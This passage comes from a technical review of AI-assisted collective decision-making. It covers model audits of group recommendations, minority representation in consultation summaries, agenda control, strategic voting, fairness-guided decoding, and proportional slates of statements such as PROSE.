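| Highest total, random ratings, user delegates | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Highest total, film ratings, no instruction | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Highest total, film ratings, user delegates | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Without an instruction, the models almost always went straight to a recommendation. When the user kept control, they went straight to a recommendation only once in 3,600 answers. In nearly all the others, they explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose.

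Du used two controls to check that the models weren't simply refusing to recommend anything. When both people had the same favourite, GPT recommended it in 100% of cases, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%, even though the user had kept control. When the favourites differed but the two rules agreed, the rates were 1.0% for GPT, 65.3% for Claude and 20.3% for Qwen. Deferring is defensible there too, because some other reasonable rule might have chosen differently.

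The models also differed in which rule their recommendations matched. When given film ratings and no rule, Qwen picked the option with the highest total more than twice as often as Claude did. In the task above, GPT and Qwen recommended C, while Claude recommended D. A group's result can therefore depend on which company's model it uses.

Inability to apply the rules doesn't explain these differences. When Du told the models which rule to use on 250 of the tasks, all 1,500 answers were correct. The selectors that did worse when given rankings had a much harder job, since they had to read 20 ballots and had no prescribed rule.

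The models also did not follow a fixed rule of their own. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. Describing the options as restaurants or trips raised the figures for GPT and Qwen to between 14% and 18%. A recommendation can match a rule without the model having applied it, and the model's own explanation may not show whether it did. The audit cites earlier work in which models' explanations of group recommendations did not clearly match what they had recommended.

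These results concern two people and numerical ratings. When two people disagree, neither is in the majority, so the results can't show whether a model would side with sixty voters or with forty. But an instruction to write a "reasonable middle ground", like the one Chooi and colleagues gave their synthesisers, also leaves the model to decide how much weight to give each opinion, and written opinions are harder to compare than numbers.

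### Are minority views missing from summaries?

Summarising public consultations tests how models weigh the opinions of much larger groups. The largest Polis conversations produce far more material than anyone can easily digest, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, worked with Anthropic on using language models to summarise these conversations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* cites two papers for the risk that such summaries favour the majority, including a 2023 paper on Polis by Small and colleagues.

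*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measures the problem using ratings from 4,500 people, who each wrote their own opinion on a question and rated, from 1 to 5, how well a model-written summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model to predict how well a summary represents any given opinion. The judge's scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model they tried.

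For two of the questions, on US tariffs and on how AI is changing people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked participants whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Those who said yes were less well represented. On the judge's 0-to-1 scale, their scores were lower by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. One point on the five-point scale corresponds to 0.125, so the gaps are up to about two thirds of a point on tariffs and about one sixth on AI.

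People can be wrong about whether their view is rare, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. One participant, for example, welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Random groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the gaps. The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap.

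The evidence that summaries represent people who considered themselves a minority less well is fairly good, but it depends on a model that predicts ratings imperfectly. When such a model predicts poorly, its predictions tend to stay close to the average, so the real gaps would be larger than measured. The model may also misinterpret unusual or hesitant opinions, in which case the real gaps would be smaller. Many of these people expressed uncertainty, and a view like "I'm not sure" is hard for any summary to represent well.

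A gap isn't necessarily unfair either. *WARP* (2026), which studies how models report a population's opinions, compares instructions for judging fairness. Under the general version, the judge picks the answer that better represents the full range of opinions, including minority views. Under a stricter version, the judge is given the true share of people holding each opinion and treats an answer as misleading if it gives a 10% minority as much weight as a 70% majority. By the stricter standard, a fair summary should give very little space to an opinion held by one person in a thousand, and that person will probably feel poorly represented.

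### Leaving out, watering down, and inventing agreement

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose 70 out of 100 people want a higher minimum wage, while the other 30 would accept one only if small firms were exempt. A summary could report the majority's view accurately but omit the exemption. It could be too vague to exclude anybody, such as "Pay should be fair to workers and employers," which hides what people disagree about. Or it could present a false consensus, such as "We all agree that the minimum wage should rise for every firm."

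These failures need different tests. Asking the 30 whether the text represents them should reveal an omission. A vague text is harder to detect this way, because people may find nothing in it to object to. It could also do well on critical epsilon if each camp prefers it to the other's demands. Detecting a false consensus requires comparing the agreement stated in the text with how people voted.

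The gaps in the summarisation study fit omission best, although its representativeness score can't rule out the other two. The evidence for vagueness is weaker. Tessler and colleagues' warning about bland statements in large groups is a prediction, and the statements in their own small groups were informative. In the Habermolt comparison, both judges rated the statements written by a single model below 2 out of 5 on average for actionability. That is consistent with vagueness, but a statement of principle can take a clear side without specifying what to do.

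The closest evidence on false consensus comes from simulated discussions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave models the beliefs of real participants and had them discuss a logic puzzle. The simulated groups converged more than the human groups, and those that agreed almost completely were mostly wrong. The effect may differ for political questions, which usually have no correct answer. Still, the result is a warning for systems like Habermolt, where agents deliberate on people's behalf. A summariser that works directly from written opinions doesn't simulate a discussion, so it can't converge in this way, but it can still misreport the opinions.

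In the audit, models that almost never mentioned the choice of rule unprompted did lay it out in nearly every case when the user kept control of that choice. This suggests that, as a precaution, a summariser could be given a similar instruction to report conflicts instead of resolving them. Whether this works with hundreds of written opinions is untested.

### Does the model control the agenda?

Deciding which options people vote on can matter as much as counting the votes. Suppose majorities form a cycle, as in the earlier example where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. A language model writes two of the three statements, and voters choose between them. X wins if the model writes X and Y, Y wins if it writes Y and Z, and Z wins if it writes Z and X. The model can therefore make any of the three win, even if every vote is counted correctly.

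Blair and Larson argue, of both the Habermas Machine and the method of Fish and colleagues, that asking for something fair leaves the model to determine what fairness means, which trade-offs to make and which parts of people's opinions to emphasise, through a process nobody can see. They also credit free text with weakening the organisers' control, because participants no longer have to choose from a preset list.

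That control can be considerable. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out that citizens' assemblies tend to inherit questions that somebody else framed, and that their organisers also select the experts. So using a model transfers a power that already existed. The main difference is that people can inspect an organiser's list and complain about what is missing, whereas nobody sees the statements a model could have written but didn't.

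One reply is to publish how the process works. *Democratic AI is Possible* includes a partial "system card", a public description of how the Habermas Machine produces statements and what human oversight it needs. Publication works well for the voting rule but less well for the model's writing. Organisers can publish the model's name and the prompt, but in the audit the same prompt often led to a different recommendation.

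Asking the model to explain its text isn't a reliable way to find out which contributions shaped it. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a model could trace a collective statement back to people's contributions, because it may invent a plausible justification. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes tracking provenance separately, by testing how similar a passage is to each contribution and whether the contribution influenced it. This could expose opinions the model invented, but the organisers would also need to list the contributions that influenced nothing to find what it left out.

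Another reply is that participants make the final decision. Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise and reject. Critiques seem to help, since they increased the minority's weight in the machine's trials. But a critic has to notice what is missing, which is much harder with a thousand opinions than with five. The developers suggest letting people see and correct the model's predictions of their preferences, and cite a 2022 study in which AI assistance helped people find more flaws in summaries.

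A vote is a weaker safeguard than a critique if the model has written every option. In the example, a vote between Y and Z can't show that X would have beaten Y. Letting participants add their own statements to the ballot would reduce the problem. Organisers can also avoid generated text by selecting from opinions that participants wrote themselves. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies ways to do this. Nobody can then weaken the wording, though the selection rule still determines whose opinions appear.

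The most cautious response is to use the text only as material for discussion. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. They would treat a model's synthesis as a compass that suggests directions, and they oppose using it to make binding decisions. A non-binding text matters less, but it can still shape the discussion that follows if it is presented as common ground. They also warn that people may rely on such texts too heavily and that politicians may use them to justify decisions they have already made.

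### Can participants gain by exaggerating?

Everything so far assumes that people report their views honestly. In the audit's task, both people could gain by misreporting theirs. If the recommendation goes to the option with the highest total rating, C wins, but the first person can raise her rating of D from 4 to 7 and make D win by 11 to 10. If it goes to the option whose lower rating is highest, D wins, but the second person can make C win by giving every other option a 0.

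If both people exaggerate, the common ground can disappear from their ratings. Suppose the first person gives D a 10, the second gives C a 10, and both give everything else a 0. C and D then have the same total, the lower of each option's two ratings is 0, and the ratings no longer show that D was tolerable to both.

Voters gain nothing by overstating how strongly they feel when they can only rank the options, but they can still gain by misreporting their order. The forty voters in the earlier example all prefer C to A. Under Borda, if just 21 of them falsely ranked C above B, C would win by 121 points to 120. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that if at least three options can win and no single voter dictates the result, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting, unless the rule leaves part of the decision to chance.

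Some rules are harder to exploit in particular cases. With equal weights, veto by consumption elects C here, and neither camp can get its favourite by lying on its ballots. The forty eat all of A in three minutes, and in that time the sixty can eat only 180 of the 240 units of B and C, so A can't be the last statement left. The sixty eat all of B even sooner, so B can't be last either. But a camp can still try to influence which statements are on the ballot, for example by adding the second wording of A that moves the core from C to A.

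Systems that work from written opinions give participants more ways to exaggerate. In the Habermas Machine, a participant who writes "I could never accept this" instead of "I'd rather not" might change both the drafts and her predicted ranking of them. The simulated election uses only the order of her predicted preferences, so overstatement affects her vote only if it changes that order. It can affect the drafts even if the order stays the same, because the model that writes them receives her actual words.

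Little is known about how often people would do this or how much it would help them. Tessler and colleagues think that the effects of strategic behaviour are hard to predict because their system is complex, but that people who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate it. They also note that strategic voting can sometimes encourage coalitions and consensus. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* examines a more hostile case, in which participants write text to skew a model's consensus statement.

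The developers' trials provide little evidence about deliberate exaggeration, because the participants had no real policy at stake. A better test would be to pay some members of each group according to how far the final statement moved towards their side, and compare the results with those from groups paid a flat fee. Repeating the test over several sessions would show whether people learn which exaggerations work.

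## Can fairness be built into the writing of the statement?

Voting rules choose among finished statements, but Blair and Larson apply social choice while the statement is being written. A language model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Their method compares the probabilities that different participants' models assign to each continuation and uses the comparison to guide the text.

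### Turning opinions into utilities

A separate model represents each participant. In the experiments on consensus statements, these models are copies of one language model, each prompted with the issue and one person's opinion and instructed to consider only that opinion. Blair and Larson treat the probability that a person's copy assigns to a statement as that person's utility for it. They calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the statement's tokens. Another copy, prompted with all the opinions, generates candidate continuations.

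In their example, one participant's opinion on the future of energy is "Go solar" and the other's is "Go nuclear". The statement begins "We should". Both participants' models give "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. The solar supporter's model then gives "with a diverse portfolio" 0.8, and the nuclear supporter's gives it 0.9. The utility of the whole statement is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for the solar supporter and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the nuclear supporter.

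| We should... | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The diverse portfolio wins if the aim is to maximize the lower of the two participants' utilities. It would also win under almost any other rule, because it gives both participants their highest utility. The numbers are only illustrative. The solar supporter's model gives two continuations of the same text probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, which add up to more than 1.

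### A lottery that no coalition can improve on

Suppose nobody had thought of the diverse portfolio. Maximising the lower utility would then select "go nuclear", where the lower utility is 0.20, and leave the solar supporter far below her favourite. Blair and Larson's first method would instead draw a statement at random, with chances that maximise the product of the participants' expected utilities. *Fair mixing* (2017) describes this product rule as a compromise between maximising the sum and maximising the minimum. Here it gives the nuclear statement a 69% chance and the solar one 31%, for expected utilities of 0.29 and 0.46. The nuclear statement gets the larger chance because the solar supporter would lose a smaller fraction of her favourite's utility under it than the nuclear supporter would lose under the solar one.

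The resulting lottery is in the ex-ante core, where "ex ante" means before the draw. A coalition of *k* people out of *n* can block a lottery if there is another one for which

(*k*/*n*) × utility under the other lottery ≥ utility under the current one

for every member, with a strict inequality for at least one. In the example, the solar supporter could block choosing "go nuclear" for certain, because half of 0.49 is 0.245, which is more than 0.20. She can't block the product lottery, which already gives her 0.29. This core differs from the proportional veto core, which applies to single statements and uses only rankings.

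Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, give a short proof that maximising the product always leads to this core. If we move a tiny amount of probability from the best lottery to another, each person's utility changes by some percentage. The product would rise if these percentages added up to more than zero, but it is already at its maximum, so they can't. So if we divide each person's utility under the other lottery by their utility under the best one, the *n* ratios add up to at most *n*. But a blocking coalition of *k* people needs each member's ratio to be at least *n*/*k*, and one to be higher, so its members' ratios alone would add up to more than *n*.

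For the hundred voters who rank A, B and C, the lottery depends on how much they like the compromise, C. Suppose A is worth 1 to the sixty and 0 to the forty, B is worth 0 to the sixty and 1 to the forty, and C is worth the same to everybody. If C is worth 0.6 or more, the product rule always picks C. If C is worth less than 0.5, the rule never picks it and instead draws A 60% of the time and B 40%.

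That second case shows the weakness of the guarantee, because after the draw the group has either A or B, and one camp has its least favourite statement. Blair and Larson write that the ex-ante core implies agreement, or even consensus, on the randomised outcome. People might well accept such a lottery as a fair way to settle a dispute, but a fair lottery doesn't make a one-sided statement common ground. The idea is better suited to budgets, because money can be divided among groups and a single statement can't. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, explain it with a budget, where no group of *x*% of the population can spend *x*% of the money in a way that makes some of its members better off and none worse off.

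Randomness is also hard to avoid. Fain and colleagues describe two people choosing between two outcomes, where each person values a different outcome and gets nothing from the other. Either choice leaves one person with nothing, so no method that picks a statement without randomness can guarantee everyone a share of the utility they could have had.

### What gets lost when the search is restricted

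To find the best lottery, the method must first list every possible statement and calculate everyone's utility for each. It then converts the lottery into probabilities for each token. If statements that start with "We should go" have half of the lottery's probability, the model writes those words half the time. Blair and Larson prove that writing this way reproduces the lottery exactly. Drawing a finished statement from the list would have the same result, so the method's fairness comes from the lottery rather than from working token by token.

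The list of possible statements quickly becomes too long. With two options for each of 50 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵ statements. Blair and Larson therefore group the tokens into blocks and choose a whole block at a time. With ten tokens per block and two options for each block, there are only 32 statements.

The guarantee then covers only those 32. Suppose two people both value one statement at 0.9 and another at 0.01, and the restriction removes the first. The product of their utilities falls from 0.81 to 0.0001, yet the lottery is still in the core because no other statement remains to compare it with. Blair and Larson prove that this loss has no upper limit. They liken the blocks to candidates in an election, where we judge the result by comparing only the candidates who ran. Adding statements to the list never lowers the best product, so a group can keep adding them for as long as it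 has computing time. But a language model still selects the continuations on the list, so it retains some of the control over the agenda that Blair and Larson criticise in earlier systems.

Multiplying probabilities also favours short statements. If each token has a probability of one third, a statement of 25 tokens has a probability of about one in 850 billion, and a statement of 50 tokens is about 850 billion times less likely than that. A lottery based on these utilities would almost never draw the longer statement, even if the extra words contained an exemption a participant had asked for. The problem is smaller if the statements on the list are about the same length.

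### Searching for one statement

Blair and Larson's second method looks for the single statement with the highest utility for the least satisfied participant. It can't check every statement, so they try two shortcuts. Lookahead examines possible continuations a few tokens long, adds only the first token of the best one, and repeats. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best unfinished statements, extends each of them, and again keeps only that number of the best. Neither is certain to find the best statement, and Blair and Larson have no fairness guarantee for the result.

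Looking ahead matters because a cautious method that considers only the next token may choose vague words to avoid commitment. "The minimum wage should rise" may look bad to a shop owner until "except in small firms" follows. Lookahead can find such a sentence if the exemption comes soon enough, but beam search may discard the opening words before reaching it.

Maximising the lowest utility also requires different people's utilities to be comparable. In the energy example without the diverse portfolio, dividing all of the solar supporter's utilities by ten would change the winner from the nuclear statement to the solar one, because she would be the less satisfied person under both, but it would not change the product lottery. A participant's model could give low probabilities to every statement because she writes in an unusual style, and the search would then give her preferences too much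 weight. Someone who wrote a more rigid opinion than she held might gain influence in the same way.

### Who wins when the test is perplexity?

Blair and Larson compared the methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, each with four or five participants. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to represent the participants, and scored each statement by its perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one in four. A statement's worst-case perplexity is its highest perplexity under any participant's model, and lower is better.

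| Method | Golden age of democracy? | UK's ties to Europe | Using animals for food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Lookahead | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best of four statements | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

Beam search should do best on this test, because it searches for text with a low worst-case perplexity under the same model that scores the statements. Lookahead has almost the same advantage. The best-of-four method also uses this score, but only to choose among finished statements. The Habermas Machine doesn't use it, since it ranks statements by predicted preference.

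The original machine is also at a disadvantage because Chinchilla wrote its statements, whereas Llama wrote all the others. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) finds that language models tend to assign lower perplexity to their own outputs, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the models' own outputs were rarely among the texts most unexpected to them. Blair and Larson acknowledge that the different model may explain the original machine's poor score. The prompted version, in which Llama wrote both the statements and the simulated critiques, scored six points better, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

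The statements give more reason for doubt. When asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy, two of the five participants said yes. In the first run, beam search produced the statement "We are not living in a golden age of democracy," which flatly contradicted those two people. Yet beam search had by far the best average score on this question. The best-of-four statement, which said that most Western countries enjoy relatively high democratic freedoms but need more accountable government, seems closer to common ground.

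In a second test, Blair and Larson had Google's Gemma 2 9B write statements on five other questions. Both Gemma and Llama scored the statements, and GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods' statements from 1 to 6 on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the average of the worst rank that GPT-4.1 assigned on any participant's behalf.

| Method | Worst-case perplexity, Gemma | Worst-case perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
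|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 statements | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 statements | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 statements | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search came a close second when Gemma scored its own text, but fell behind lookahead and all three best-of methods when Llama scored it. Lookahead came last when GPT-4.1 ranked the statements. Random rankings for four participants would have given an average worst rank of about 5.2, so only the best of 10 and the best of 50 did clearly better than chance. On this evidence, writing many complete statements and picking the best works at least as well as steering each token.

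More searching didn't reliably help either. Keeping eight unfinished statements instead of four worsened beam search's perplexity from 7.84 to 12.56, as measured with Gemma. Blair and Larson think the search discards good statements too early because it scores them before they are complete.

They also ran beam search once with 41 participants from a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the worst-case perplexity was 3.29. That is barely higher than with four or five people, although the least satisfied of 41 people should be much harder to satisfy. The participants may have agreed on a lot, but the score may also mainly reflect how predictable the text was, since it listed familiar local priorities such as housing, public transport and better roads.

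### Does a likely statement mean an acceptable one?

The approach depends on whether people prefer the statements to which their models assign high probability. Blair and Larson tested this with data from Fish and colleagues, in which 42 people had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. Llama calculated how likely each statement was as a paraphrase of a person's opinion. Blair and Larson measured how well the order of these scores matched the order of each person's ratings.

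The match improved as Llama received more of the opinion, from the last quarter of the words up to the full text. This suggests that the scores respond to what people think and that longer opinions would help. But Blair and Larson call the correlation somewhat low even with the full text. The test also used the average log-probability per token, which removes most of the effect of length, whereas the lottery uses the probability of the whole statement. And the test compared statements for only one person at a time, so we can't tell from it whether the scores identify the least satisfied person in a group.

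A second check looked at individual words, using nearly identical sentences given to Llama with and without a short user profile. When the profile gave the time as morning, swapping "spaghetti" for "pancakes" in a sentence about the next meal had its largest effect at that word. A profile favouring stricter gun control had a similar effect on "less" and "more" strict. So a prompt can change the probabilities of the right words, at least in simple cases.

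This check measured the difference that the profile made, but the search for a consensus statement uses the plain probability, which can be high for everyone just because a phrase is common. The idea that a model's token probabilities can serve as rewards comes from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), who studied models trained on people's comparisons in *From r to Q*. In that theory, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, a token's reward depends on how much more likely it is under the trained model than under a reference model. The search could make the same kind of comparison by measuring how much more likely a token is with a participant's opinion in the prompt than without it, which would give less credit to stock phrases.

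Another option is to replace likelihood with a reward trained on people's judgements. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) steer a model's writing to maximise its lowest reward across up to ten objectives, such as helpfulness and safety. They report better worst-case results for their method than for those they compared it with. Participants could replace the objectives, with a reward model like the Habermas Machine's predicting how each person would judge the text. The system would still need scores that are comparable between people to identify who was least satisfied.

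## What can be done when no single statement represents everyone?

A single statement has to work for both the majority and the minority, whether a voting rule picks it or a language model writes it. Fish and colleagues instead use a process that returns a slate, a small set of statements that together represent a population and may contradict one another. The process must then give each group its fair share of the slate.

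### What a group can claim

Suppose a slate of *k* statements has to represent *n* people. Each statement represents *n*/*k* of them, rounded up or down, and each person has exactly one statement. Let u_i(α) be person *i*'s rating of statement α, and ω(i) the statement that represents her. The slate satisfies balanced justified representation if there is a way of dividing up the people that gives no group *S* a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if, for some statement α and some rating θ (theta):

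- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for every member, so they all rate α at θ or higher
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every member, so they all rate their own statement below θ.

One well-served member is enough to defeat a complaint, even if everyone else in the group is badly served.

The equal division matters because an older axiom, justified representation, lets one statement represent any number of people. Suppose three statements have to represent three people, two of whom support a new road while the third opposes it. One statement for the road and two against it would satisfy the older axiom, because everyone approves of at least one statement. This selection would fail the balanced version, in which each statement represents one person, because one of the road's supporters would be represented by a statement against it. *Algorithmic Approaches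 to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* gives a larger example, in which two popular opinions out of seven might satisfy the older axiom and leave the other five places unconstrained. It calls the balanced version perhaps the most intuitive of the stronger axioms, but notes that redundant opinions are unwelcome in a small selection.

### Ten people and two statements

Fish and colleagues build the slate one statement at a time. They ask for the statement that best serves a group of the right size, match that group to it, set those people aside, and repeat with the rest. In a scaled-down version of the earlier example, six people favour A, four favour B, and all ten find C tolerable. Each person rates the statements from 0 to 6.

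| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Each of the four | 0 | 6 | 3 |

With two statements, each represents five people.

1. The process looks for the statement whose fifth-highest rating is best. That rating is 6 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C, so A joins the slate.
2. It matches A to five of the six people who favour it and sets them aside.
3. One supporter of A and four supporters of B remain. The fifth-highest rating among them is 0 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C, so C joins the slate and represents all five.

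The four don't get B because a group needs at least five people to be entitled to a statement. The guarantee would even permit a slate with two wordings of A, since only those four would be badly served.

The process always satisfies the guarantee if it gets perfect answers. Suppose a group of at least *n*/*k* people all rate some statement at θ or higher. When the process first matches one of them, the whole group is still waiting, so their statement is available and has enough ratings of at least θ. The process picks a statement that does at least as well and matches it to the people who rate it highest. The group member it matches must therefore rate her statement at θ or higher, which rules out the complaint.

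Each request for a statement has to include information about everyone not yet represented, which becomes impractical with a large population. Fish and colleagues prove that if a request can cover only an eighth of the participants, the number of requests needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the population. The proof uses contrived populations in which every small group has its own statement that only its members like.

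If opinions are less complicated than that, a random sample of people is enough for each request, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. The VC dimension measures this complexity. Here it is the size of the largest group in which, for every possible subset, there is a statement that exactly those members rate above some threshold. If opinions varied along three dimensions and people preferred statements close to their own position, it would be 4. The sample size also grows with the fourth power of *k*, so long slates need much larger samples.

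### How a language model answers the queries

Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both kinds of query. To predict a rating, they gave the model a participant's survey answers, her ratings of other statements, and her reasons for those ratings. The model assigned a probability to each level from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and the researchers used the probability-weighted average of the levels as the predicted rating.

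They tested this on 100 people who had each rated five example statements. They hid one rating at a time and had the model predict it from the rest. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two ratings came from different people rating the same statement, it did so 83.3% of the time, so it wasn't merely recognising popular statements.

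Writing statements was harder, because GPT-4o wrote well for a given group but was poor at finding groups of people who could agree. So the researchers had it rate how well each participant's views fitted 50 short points taken from the survey answers, and used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar ratings. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each of several groups, aiming to satisfy that group's least satisfied member. Finally, the process predicted everyone's rating of each draft and kept the best draft.

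To test the generated statements, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four and compared a generated statement with the ones the four members had written themselves. The generated statement had the highest minimum rating in 61.1% of groups, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than the members' own. The best of four generated statements had the highest minimum rating in 79.0% of groups. These ratings are predicted, so the test would not show whether GPT-4o rates its own writing higher than people would.

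Because the proof assumes that the model answers perfectly, Fish and colleagues recommend checking the slate with real votes when the stakes are high. Participants would vote on the slate and on statements that other participants wrote, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a group a valid complaint. This protects people from the model's errors as long as some participant wrote the statement that the slate lacks.

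### A trial on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. They balanced the sample by gender and 2020 presidential vote, and removed submissions that were very careless or appeared to come from a chatbot. Participants answered four open questions about abortion, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated the five example statements. From these answers, the process generated a slate of five statements.

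Three of the five statements say in similar words that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. One says it should be illegal in most cases. The last expresses unease about abortion but would allow it after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger, and calls for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

A new sample of 100 people then judged this slate and a baseline slate that GPT-4o had written in a single call after reading all of the first sample's open answers. They saw all ten statements in random order and rated how well each captured their view. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

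| | Slate from the process | Slate from a single call |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of own statement (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |

The process therefore represented 84 people "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a strong result, since the average rating over all ten statements was 2.74 and these people had not supplied the opinions behind the slate. But the single call represented 78 people that well, and a difference of six people in a hundred could be due to chance. The figures also reflect each person's rating of just one statement, which the researchers matched to that person after seeing the ratings. Nobody judged whether the slate as a whole fairly represented the country.

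Fish and colleagues also looked for valid complaints by comparing each slate with the statements on the other. A complaint is valid only if at least 20 people share it. The largest group they found against their own slate had five people, who wanted a complete ban on abortion. The largest they found against the baseline had nine, who wanted a more fitting pro-choice statement. Neither slate failed, but each was tested against only five of the many statements one could write.

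*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* documents that ordinary summaries tend to under-represent minorities. A slate of five corrects this only for groups of about a fifth of the population or more, because smaller groups aren't guaranteed a statement of their own. In the first sample, about eight people favoured the example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but no statement on the slate took that position. The baseline slate had one that came close.

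### Sharing out words instead of statements

When the number of statements is fixed, a popular view may take up three nearly identical ones, which is wasteful. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia limit the total number of words instead. A large group can then have one long statement, and the number of statements doesn't have to be set beforehand. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, they describe the aim as letting *x*% of users control about *x*% of the words.

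With a budget of *B* words, each of *n* people controls *B*/*n* of them. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, so a ten-word statement needs five supporters. The process first searches for statements of different lengths that people would rate very highly. Whenever a statement's supporters together control enough words for it, the process adds it to the slate and sets those supporters aside. When no length works any more, the process lowers the required rating and searches again.

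Boehmer and colleagues also prove what the process guarantees when the model makes mistakes. They describe the mistakes with four numbers:

- β (beta), the largest error in any predicted rating
- γ (gamma), the share of the attainable supporters that a generated statement is sure to win
- δ (delta), how far those supporters' ratings may fall short of the level requested
- μ (mu), which is below 1 if the model searches only among statements shorter than the limit allows.

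A group can then have a valid complaint only if it is smaller than 1/(γμ) times the normal size, or if at least one member rates her own statement no more than 2β + δ below θ. Suppose predictions are off by at most one level, generated statements win at least 80% of the attainable supporters, and there are no other errors. Then a group at least 25% larger than normal cannot have a valid complaint if all its members rate their own statement more than two levels below θ.

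The proof assumes a limit on the largest error, but tests of a model usually measure the average error. The average error of 0.93 in the abortion data doesn't show how wrong the worst prediction was. In simulations with artificial opinions, Boehmer and colleagues found that the slates did much better than the guarantee requires.

### The system in practice

Their working system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), uses GPT-4o and needs only a text from each person and a word limit. GPT-4o tended to rate short, generic statements too favourably, so PROSE deducts points when a statement leaves out the details of a person's view. To save computing, it tries only some of the possible lengths, so the proof for imperfect answers doesn't strictly cover it.

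Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug. They chose the reviews so that favourable ones didn't dominate. A fourth set contained comments by 41 people from the Polis consultation in Bowling Green. They compared PROSE with four baselines: a version of PROSE with five statements of any length, a clustering method that produced one statement per cluster, a single call to GPT-4o with people's texts, and a single call without them.

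The table gives the average score of people's own statements, from 1 to 6. The percentages are the share of 100 sampled statements that gave some group a valid complaint, so lower is better.

| Method | Birth control, even ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
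| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single call with people's texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Single call with the topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE did best throughout, and its lead in average score was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were on the weight-loss drug. The version with five statements lost even though its slates were two to three times as long, apparently because five statements couldn't cover every opinion.

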